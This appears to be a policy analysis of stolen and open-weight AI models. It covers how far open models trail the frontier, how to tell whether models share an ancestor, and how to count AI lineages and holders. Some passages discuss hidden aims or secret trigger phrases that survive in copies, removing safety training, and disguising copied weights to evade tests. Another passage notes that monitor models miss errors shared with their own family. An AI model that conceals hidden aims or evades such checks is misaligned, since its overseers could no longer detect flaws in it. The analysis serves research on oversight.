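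AISI looked only at cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
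| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

All these estimates lie between three and seven months, but they are less precise than they look. AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its July figure suggested that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that they may not have been, although the two organisations used different tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November so that developers could not train on most of its questions. If open developers have trained on public tests more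 than closed developers have, the true lag is longer than estimated. On the other hand, Interconnects points out that standard tests leave out the coding tools that companies train their models to use, so the scores don't fully reflect how people use the models.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. AISI notes that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber skill it had seen, and that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyberattacks when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

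Raschka's figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro show how a model's weights age. When the weights came out on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind, counting from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the unchanged model was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed.

A newly stolen copy of the leader's model would start with no lag. Open models lag mostly because their developers need time to train a model as good as the leader's, and a thief skips that step. A thief could even start ahead of the best public models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief inside a company's network might take a model the company had held back, as Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

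The thief's advantage over everyone else lasts until an open model is as good as the stolen one. If open models trail the leader by L months and the stolen copy is running s months after the leader's launch, the advantage lasts L − s months. Suppose a company limits outgoing traffic so tightly that the transfer takes three months, and the thief starts on launch day and needs another month to set the model up. If open models trail by four months in general ability, the copy is no better than an open model by the time it runs. For cyberattacks, where the lag is six or seven months, the thief would have an advantage for two or three months. A thief who got the model before its launch would have longer.

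A holder of copied weights would have to steal repeatedly to stay at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's table of models, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 about ten weeks apart. Matching that pace would take about five thefts a year. If each theft has a one in five chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stay secret is only about one in three.

A copied model keeps its dangerous abilities as it ages. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. After that, attackers can still use an old copy against any system that nobody has fixed. The attacks on Firefox used an open model that was months behind the leading models.

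### When hardware limits return

Running a frontier model can take far fewer chips than training one. DeepSeek could get 16,000 Huawei chips, less than a tenth of what Liang Wenfeng said it needed to train a frontier model. Running 30,000 agents takes at least 1,300 B300s. Even if the same work took ten times as many Huawei chips, the minimum would be 13,000. A company that cannot train a frontier model could therefore have enough hardware to run one as a research staff of AI agents.

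With scarce chips, such a holder could still use a copy for its own research but could not serve the public as the leaders do. Running three million agents at once, a hundred times Anthropic's internal figure, would take at least 130,000 B300s. So would running 30,000 agents if the best results came to depend on a hundred times as much computing for each task, as Ord imagined. Copying the weights again would not help in either case, because each chip can do only so much work.

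A holder could try to rent the hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 article reporting that the frontier companies don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so others hold much of it. This helps people who run published models, but someone with a stolen model would have to trust a cloud company not to notice or report it, and a government would probably use its own data centres. Renting may also become more expensive. The same list includes an estimate that memory, which a trillion-weight model needs most, now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

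Premise 4 is therefore true of some holders for a limited time. A state with several thousand chips and a fresh copy of the best model would be at the frontier for military and intelligence purposes. It would fall behind within months unless it also stole the next model or had the chips and people to train its own. A startup that downloads Kimi K2 to run inside its product holds the weights of a strong model but would not count as a leader.

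## What makes two AI systems one lineage or two

Premise 4 also has a weaker form, in which someone who gets a copy of a frontier model may not become a leader but might still add a lineage. Whether they do depends on what makes two AI systems one lineage or two, and people answer that question differently, sometimes without noticing.

### Descent, control and behaviour

One criterion is descent, which groups models whose weights derive from the same original training run. Another is control, which separates systems controlled by different organisations. A third is behaviour, which separates systems that respond differently to the same prompts.

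These criteria can conflict. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the programming tool Cursor in August 2026, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 therefore has the same owner as Grok but shares its ancestry with Moonshot's Kimi models instead.

Five harder cases also come out differently depending on the criterion.

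| Case | Same original training run? | Same controller? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy that a rival state runs | Yes | No | Yes, given the same instructions |
| Copy without its safety training | Yes | Usually not | Yes, except on requests the original refuses |
| Copy that someone has trained much further | Yes | Usually not | Partly |
| Two models that developers trained separately on much the same data | No | Either | More than chance would predict |
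| Distilled student | No, unless it started from the teacher's base model | Usually not | Partly, on topics the distiller asked about |

A diplomat who needs signatures on a treaty should count the parties that control AI systems. Someone worried about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, also has to consider which systems descend from the same model. Training can leave an unnoticed flaw, such as a hidden aim or a secret phrase that changes the model's behaviour, and every copy of the weights has it too.

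Suppose each training run has a one in five chance of leaving a serious hidden flaw, independently of the others. If three developers each train a model, the chance that all three models are flawed is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 49 per cent. If three organisations run copies of one model, both chances are 20 per cent. Copies are therefore safer than separately trained models if a single flawed system is enough to cause a disaster, but more dangerous if safety depends on at least one sound system to catch the others.

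Different parties can control copies that share the same flaw. A rival state's exact copy of an American model would follow that state's orders, including orders to act against the developer. If the developer later found the flaw and trained it out of its own version, the flaw would remain in the stolen copy. One advantage of shared descent is that a test on any copy gives information about all of them, provided the holders share their results.

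Removing the safety training changes little of this. Stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. The stripped copy will help with requests that the original refuses, which matters a great deal to anyone counting dangerous users. But the process targets refusals and isn't designed to find hidden aims, so a forecaster should assume that any hidden aim in the original is still there.

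### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

A model's name and documentation may hide its origin, but its weights usually reveal it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their developers started them from separate sets of random weights. Because this definition considers only the descent of the weights, two models can be independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

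The method relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in a neural network. Each layer has thousands of these units, which compute intermediate values, and shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Random starting weights have no preferred order, and ordinary training doesn't create one, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained model. When someone tunes a copy of a model, though, the fifth unit keeps its position and changes little.

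The test measures how similar two models' weights are with the units in their existing order. It then shuffles the units of one model T times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the unshuffled one did, then

p = (k + 1)/(T + 1).

For independent models, p is equally likely to take any of its possible values. For related models, shuffling destroys the match, so k is zero and p takes its smallest possible value, which is 0.01 with 99 shuffles. A second version of the test can give stronger evidence without millions of shuffles. It pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both models.

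Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same design as the smallest Llama. Developers had trained six of them from scratch and made the rest by training existing models further. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an ancestor, and the tests identified all 69. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the faster version of the test gave p-values too small for the computer to store.

The tests linked the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 even after Llemma had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2. They also confirmed that the Mistral model leaked in January 2024 descends from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

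Comparing the models' answers worked much less well. Llama 2's next-word probabilities are closer to those of two models that share no ancestor with it than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. A forecaster who grouped models by similarity of output would have put Llama 2 with unrelated models.

A copy is easy to disguise. Zhu and colleagues shuffled and rotated the weights of Llama 2 without changing its answers, then compared the result with the original. The faster version of the test gave a p-value of 0.52 for the weights and 0.32 for the hidden-unit activations, so the copy looked unrelated to the original.

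They therefore designed a more robust test. In these models, each hidden unit multiplies two separately computed numbers, a "gate" value and an "up" value. Anyone who reorders the gates has to reorder the up values the same way, or the model stops working. The robust test matches the gates of the two models, separately matches the up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It identified the disguised copies of Llama 2 and again separated the 69 related pairs from the rest.

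However, the robust test has no mathematical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues can only show that its results spread out evenly for unrelated pairs, as a proper p-value would. They also tried a harder disguise, replacing a layer's main block with one twice as wide and training it to imitate the original. They did this to each of 32 layers, one at a time, and the test found the relationship every time. But they never replaced all 32 at once, which a determined thief might try.

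The tests cannot show whether one model descends from the other or both come from a common parent. They also require both sets of weights, which are available in disputes over published models. But a government running a stolen model in secret is unlikely to submit it for testing, so the forecaster has to infer descent from spies' reports, network logs or the model's answers.

### Family trees of published models

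Researchers have drawn family trees for models whose makers disclose what they started from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as having one root, a pretrained model, and exactly one parent for every other model. It assumes that no intermediate models are missing, which is reasonable for a test collection but would fail where someone had stolen or privately tuned a model.

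The largest study is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It found sprawling families of very different sizes, whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. But some of the traits it tracks are licences, supported languages and documentation length, which people copy along with the weights. This makes the resemblance weaker evidence that relatives behave alike.

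*PhyloLM* (2024) used models' outputs instead, treating them somewhat as biologists treat genes. Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom models mostly fell into distinct branches, so a detailed comparison of outputs can do better than the simple one that failed for CodeLlama. GPT-3, OPT and some Falcon models were harder to separate, although different organisations trained them. The method also rebuilt a small tree of Mistral models whose history was known, getting the shape nearly right but putting the wrong model at the root.

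A model can have several parents, so a family of models is not always a tree. The 143 models of the Qwen 2.5-7B family in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) include some that people made by averaging their parents' weights. Averaging usually works only for models that started from the same weights, so these merges mostly join branches of one family and leave the number of lineages unchanged.

Models spliced together from several sources are harder to assign to a lineage. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model of mixed design, took some of its layers from Mistral's 7-billion-weight model and others from elsewhere. It belongs partly to Mistral's lineage and may inherit any flaw in the shared layers, though nobody can tell from the family tree whether it has.

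### Products built on other companies' weights

The House committees examined three American companies that use Chinese open models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb built its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap", as Jones reported.

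The committees' chairmen worry that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. Each product then has the original's "training and behavior without disclosing its origin", they write. They are right that this makes a model's origin hard to trace. Whether the original behaviour persists depends on how much the company changes the model, and Cursor made extensive changes.

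The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 and continued its pretraining on a large body of mostly code. Most of the computing for this stage used sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. Cursor then ran a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief one on specific coding tasks, before moving on to reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

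Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights. Cursor says 85 per cent of its computing went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent is Moonshot's original run, Cursor's training used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot's. That ratio probably overstates how far the weights have moved, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts. The ratio is still far above Llemma's 37.5 per cent, so the results for Llemma don't show whether Composer 2.5's descent from Kimi would be detectable.

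Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.2 for Cursor's previous model. The comparison leaves out Kimi K2.5, so it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's skill Cursor added.

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't disclose that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. It did so only later. In a public reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised partnership through Fireworks. Nothing in the affair suggests theft, but outsiders counting models by brand would have wrongly counted Composer 2 as a separate lineage.

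The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components behind an AI product. If it recorded the original training run, it would identify cases like Composer 2. A rule based only on ownership would miss them, since Composer 2's owner is American.

When SpaceX bought Cursor, it gained control of Cursor's Kimi-derived model, but the model's descent did not change. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. It has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI arm, using ten times as much total computing. That model would not descend from Kimi, even if Cursor trained it on the same code and gave it the same name.

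Other companies have followed Cursor's earlier approach. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. The same article cites a Hugging Face report that groups American models built on Chinese ones with others that "leverage artifacts from Chinese labs", such as Thinking Machines' Inkling. This grouping makes sense for measuring Chinese influence but not for counting lineages, because Harvey tuned Kimi's weights, whereas Thinking Machines trained its own and used Kimi only to produce data.

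South Korea's government has applied the descent criterion more strictly than anyone else in these cases. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of five teams it had chosen to build national AI models, for failing its test of independence. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that Naver's model had scored well but used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, with weights from Qwen. The ministry said developers must reset the weights and train them from scratch. Naver replied that it had designed the rest of the model itself and could replace the encoder at any time.

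Critics called the rule too narrow because most developers reuse such components, and some suspected that an American encoder would have passed. Reuse is indeed common, so if one borrowed component disqualified a model, there would be far fewer independent lineages. For most purposes, though, Naver's language model is its own.

### Separately trained models that make the same mistakes

Developers who train models from scratch still use much of the same internet text. Zhu and colleagues tested whether that could make one model look descended from another when it wasn't. They trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests didn't flag the two as related after 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens.

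By 18 billion tokens the result was slightly less clear, because the robust test's value had fallen at every stage, from 0.81 to 0.03. That may be chance, since there were only four readings from one pair of models. But 18 billion tokens is less than 1 per cent of Llama 2's training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with fully trained twins.

Models with separate lineages can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60 per cent of their shared mistakes, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed on 42 per cent,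 compared with 13 per cent from guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. In their regression, agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Forecasters count the most accurate models as leaders, so separate training may produce less diversity among leading models than among weaker ones.

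Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

Some of this agreement comes from how the tests are made. Multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers that people who never met would also choose, so models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing a mistake, which could partly explain why better models agree more. A group of human experts would be a better comparison than random guessing for judging whether models are unusually alike.

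The effect also varies from question to question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed, the most popular wrong answer would have drawn about 23 per cent of them. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100 per cent.

Shared mistakes have practical consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of the gap is legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere.

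Researchers also used models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and the effect was larger for models from its own family. This is a problem for using one AI system to monitor another. A copy of the monitored system is the worst choice, and a separately trained model is better but not fully independent.

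Shared errors can also suggest that two models have an undisclosed relationship. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. For two Llama models known to be related, the figure was 97 per cent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between Google's model and Writer's. A common origin seems likely, but Google hasn't published its model's weights, so outsiders cannot test for one.

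None of these studies measures whether separately trained models share aims. Exam mistakes come from gaps in knowledge and misleading questions, whereas a hidden aim would probably come from how developers reward a model during training. Developers who use similar rewards could well produce similar flaws. Until someone measures whether they do, the three-model example above is optimistic in assuming independence.

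A distilled student falls between these twins and a true descendant. By descent it is a separate lineage, but it may pick up more from its teacher than its maker intended. Tang and colleagues found that a preference can pass even between models that don't share starting weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which researchers use the teacher only to score and select existing examples, and the student trains on the selected ones. A company that uses Claude only to clean its data might therefore still end up with a model that has some of Claude's leanings.

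How far this applies to real products is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small correction to the weights. If so, a developer that trains all of its model's weights faces less risk from it. Either way, a hidden flaw is much more likely to reach a copy than to reach a student.

### When a descendant becomes distinct

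If lineage is defined by descent, a copied model stays in its original lineage no matter how much further training it gets. A new lineage begins when someone trains a model from random weights. This rule is harsh for Composer 2.5, because it puts that model in the same family as an unmodified download of Kimi. But the boundary is clear, and anyone with both sets of weights can often check it.

Treating Composer and Kimi as one lineage is also the cautious choice for someone worried about hidden flaws. If Cursor showed that a known fault of Kimi's had disappeared from Composer, a forecaster could treat the two as distinct for that fault. Nobody can run the same check for an undiscovered flaw. Long training on code might remove it, or might leave it alone because the flaw never affects the code. Without evidence, a forecaster should expect a flaw in Kimi to be in Composer as well, with less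 confidence the more training lies between them.

Behaviour is a better guide for a customer choosing a product, and a descendant with heavy further training can behave distinctly long before anyone resets its weights. If the test is who controls the model, a descendant can be distinct from the start, as Composer is, because Moonshot has no say over it.

Premise 4 is therefore false for exact copies if the forecaster is counting lineages. A rival state that steals a frontier model adds a holder with its own aims but does not add a lineage. Neither does a hobbyist who strips out a model's refusals. Cursor will add a lineage only if it finishes the model it is training from scratch. Dropping Composer would not remove a lineage, because Composer belongs to the Kimi family, which would continue without it.

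## Whether hardware comparisons undercount AI lineages

Comparisons with physical industries suggest between two and nine AI leaders. Copying makes that range too low only if copies add to what the forecaster is counting. Each copy that reaches someone new adds a holder but not a lineage, and it adds a developer only if the recipient then trains its own model.

### How many developers there are

Counts of today's developers differ about sixfold even before accounting for copying. Goldstein and Salib count three companies at the very frontier in 2026, or "maybe three and a half" with xAI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a concentration index equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size.

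This is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Unequal shares lower that number, so a market of four companies with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent scores 5,200, equivalent to about 1.9 equal companies. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal companies.

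Akimitsu puts the index for developers at about 490 in 2025, which is equivalent to about 20 equal-sized developers (10,000 divided by 490). The index appears to use each developer's share of releases in a sample of 164 frontier models that year. If so, a company that releases eight modest models has eight times the share of one that releases only the best model in the world. The figure is therefore a fair guide to how many organisations build large models, but it doesn't show well how many of them lead.

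Akimitsu also measures use, with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest developer had 19 per cent of the traffic and the index was 1,149, equivalent to 8.7 companies of equal size. The figure of 8.7 is probably too high for the whole market, because people use OpenRouter to switch between models, whereas most of ChatGPT's 900 million users go straight to OpenAI. The calculation also omits the squares of the smallest companies' shares, which makes the index slightly too low.

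Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives a lower figure. Du's concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 to 4.8 equal-sized companies, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The three datasets that Du lists cover prices and models rather than sales, so it is unclear where the market shares come from.

Another approach is to count the developers that have passed a fixed level of performance. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article summarising Korinek and Vipra's work, reports that 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024.

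| What the count measures | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the very frontier (Goldstein and Salib) | 2026 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Market shares (Du) | Early 2026 | 4.8 |
| Use on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 8.7 |
| Companies past the original GPT-4 (INET) | October 2024 | 14 |
| Model releases by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | About 20 |
| Model releases by country (Akimitsu) | 2026, part of the year | 1.8 |

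The last row, which matters to diplomats, shows that Akimitsu's index for the countries where developers are based rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. This is equivalent to a fall from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. The 2026 value covers only 23 models, but American and Chinese organisations had already released 147 of the 164 models in 2025.

Akimitsu applies the same index to physical industries, so the scores are directly comparable. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, is made by three companies and scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal-sized firms. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, scores 8,100, or 1.2 firms. ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, or 7.1 firms.

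Amodei's comparison with the cloud therefore holds up fairly well, since 7.1 is close to the 8.7 for use of AI models. A forecaster who looked only at the chip supply chain would have expected too few sellers. Copying could explain the larger number, but so could the low cost of catching up that Goldstein and Salib describe.

### A forecast of frontier models to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would pass certain amounts of training computation by the end of each year. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and an American export rule of January 2025 used 10²⁶.

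They assume that the computing power the world uses for AI grows about 4.1-fold each year. They also assume that 40 per cent of it goes to training models that companies release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They divide this training share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, when about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

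The result depends heavily on s, the share of the year's training computation that the largest model takes. A typical model in the top group is about 0.32 times the size of the largest, so the group contains roughly 0.9/(0.32s), or 2.8/s, models. If s is 5 per cent, that gives 56 models, and if it is 50 per cent, only five or six.

The largest run's share of all training computation also limits how many developers can make runs of that size. If the share is half, at most two can. GPT-3 took 46 per cent in 2020 and the largest model of 2024 took about 10 per cent, so the limit rose from two to about ten. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Inflection was a poor example, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in 2024.

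The table gives their median forecasts, with the range that they thought 90 per cent likely.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
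| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Early evidence fits Kumar and Manning's forecasts. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23, and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, matching the median forecast. The forecast of no model above 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 seems right too, since Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used 24 times GPT-4's training computation, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning also report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted it to data from those years. None of this tests the faster growth they expect from 2026 on.

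The forecast is for the number of models, and there are far fewer developers than models. Three companies each releasing five models a year, about Anthropic's recent pace, would account for all 15 models near the frontier in a typical year. Several of those 15 might share a base model.

In this forecast, the number of models above a fixed amount of computation nearly quadruples in three years, while the number close to the largest model barely changes. Counts in physical industries also use both fixed and moving thresholds. A country that can build a 1945-style bomb is a nuclear state for as long as it keeps that ability, but a chipmaker drops off the leading edge if it stops advancing. INET's 14 companies passed a fixed threshold, so their number could fall only if some gave up, whereas Goldstein and Salib's three are keeping up with a moving one.

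Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, predicted that many more companies would reach the frontier if ever-larger pretraining runs stopped being worthwhile, because the need for enormous chip clusters had kept the group small. This has only partly happened. GPT-5 had a smaller pretraining run than GPT-4.5, but xAI kept building larger models, and Goldstein and Salib still found about three companies at the very front.

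The number of developers close behind them has grown. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. On the Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of votes against its rival. Many developers can therefore look like leaders to an ordinary user, even though only three are at the front on harder tests.

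### Holders

Suppose there are D developers, each holding its own weights. The weights of a share q of them get out, and each of those sets reaches r other parties capable of using it. The number of holders is then

H = D + Dqr = D(1 + qr).

Neither q nor r can be negative, so H is never less than D. If any weights reach another capable party, a count of developers understates the number of holders by a factor of 1 + qr. In a hypothetical case where one of three developers loses its weights to two governments, q is one third, r is two and H is five. With three developers, the number of holders would exceed the nine nuclear states only if qr were above two, for example if two of the developers each lost their weights to more than three capable parties.

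Most of the uncertainty comes from how "capable" is defined. If it means able to run a copy at all, a popular release such as Kimi K2 could easily have thousands of new holders, and H is no longer comparable to any count from heavy industry. If it means able to run 30,000 agents, which takes at least $80 million of servers, r might be a few dozen even for a model that anyone can download.

The formula also overstates the number of separate holders when the same parties collect several models. If three developers all lost their weights to the same two governments, the formula would give nine holders, but only five organisations would have frontier weights. Copies also age, so a forecaster interested in the frontier should count a copy only while it is fresh. A government that steals one model a year and stays ahead of the open models for three months adds, on average, a quarter of a holder.

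Copying therefore makes hardware comparisons undercount AI holders, but part of the error comes from using the number of makers to forecast the number of owners. Three countries make stealth fighters, while about 14 fly them (the 12 with F-35s in service, plus China and Russia). The formula fits this case when qr is about 3.7. For nuclear weapons qr is zero, since all nine owners are also makers. A forecaster could instead start from the number of owners in physical industries and get a higher estimate of AI holders. That estimate could still be too low for published models, because nobody has to build each copy.

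### Lineages weighted by use

A plain count of lineages doesn't change when someone copies a model, but it treats a model with a hundred million users and one with a hundred as equals. A forecaster worried that one hidden flaw could affect most of the world's AI systems needs to know how use is spread. The effective number of lineages gives less weight to systems that few people use or that closely resemble others. Ecologists measure the diversity of species in a similar way. The formula is

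effective number = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ.

Here pᵢ is system i's share of all use. Z is a table of similarities, in which Zᵢⱼ is 1 if systems i and j are the same for the forecaster's purpose and 0 if they have nothing in common. (Zp)ᵢ is the sum of all systems' shares of use, each multiplied by that system's similarity to i. The whole sum is the average similarity between the systems behind two randomly chosen uses. If no two systems have anything in common, the sum is p₁² + p₂² and so on, and the formula gives the same answer as dividing 10,000 by the concentration index.

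If similarity means shared descent, Z is 1 for two systems from the same original training run and 0 otherwise. The examples in this table are invented, and each has three lineages.

| Example | Share of use by lineage | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three unlike models with equal use | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Two copies of one model join them, and all five systems have equal use | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.27 |
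| One leader and two trailing models | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.52 |
| Copies of one trailing model take 0.2 from the leader | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.17 |
| Copies of the leader take 0.05 from each trailing model | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.23 |

Adding two copies of one of three equal models raises the number of holders from three to five but lowers the effective number of lineages from 3 to 2.27, because three of the five systems now share an ancestor. In another example, copies of a trailing model win users from the leader, and the effective number rises from 1.52 to 2.17 even though nobody has trained a new model.

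The direction follows a simple rule. Suppose copies move a share d of all use from a lineage with share a to one with share b. The sum of squares changes by

(a − d)² + (b + d)² − a² − b² = −2d(a − b − d).

The sum falls, and the effective number rises, as long as d is smaller than a − b. Copies of a small lineage therefore leave use more evenly spread than before, until they have taken so much from the leader that the two lineages have swapped shares. Copies of the largest lineage always concentrate use.

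Developers that trail the leaders publish most of the strong open-weight models, so releasing weights should so far have raised the effective number of developers. Consistent with that, Raman and colleagues found that the effective number on OpenRouter, unadjusted for similarity, grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. If it ended near Akimitsu's 8.7, it would have started at about three. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. Lower prices and better models would also have attracted users, so release can't account for all of the growth.

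These figures count developers by name, so they may overstate the number of lineages. Cursor's Composer, for example, would be grouped with Kimi if models were counted by descent. OpenRouter's data also exclude copies that people run on their own machines, so the most widely downloaded families probably have a larger share of use than the data suggest. Theft would have the opposite effect from release, since a thief would want the leader's model. But if a government used a stolen model only for intelligence work, the shares of use would hardly change, no matter how important the copy was.

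The result also changes if Z measures behaviour. Kim and colleagues' figures for shared mistakes, 60 per cent agreement against 33 per cent from guessing, give a rough similarity of (60 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 0.4. With n models in equal use and a similarity z between every pair, the formula becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)z). Three separately trained models then have an effective number of 1.67 and ten have 2.17, and the effective number stays below 1/z, or 2.5, however many models there are. Copying matters less here because the models were already alike. Adding two copies of one of the three models lowers the effective number only from 1.67 to 1.51.

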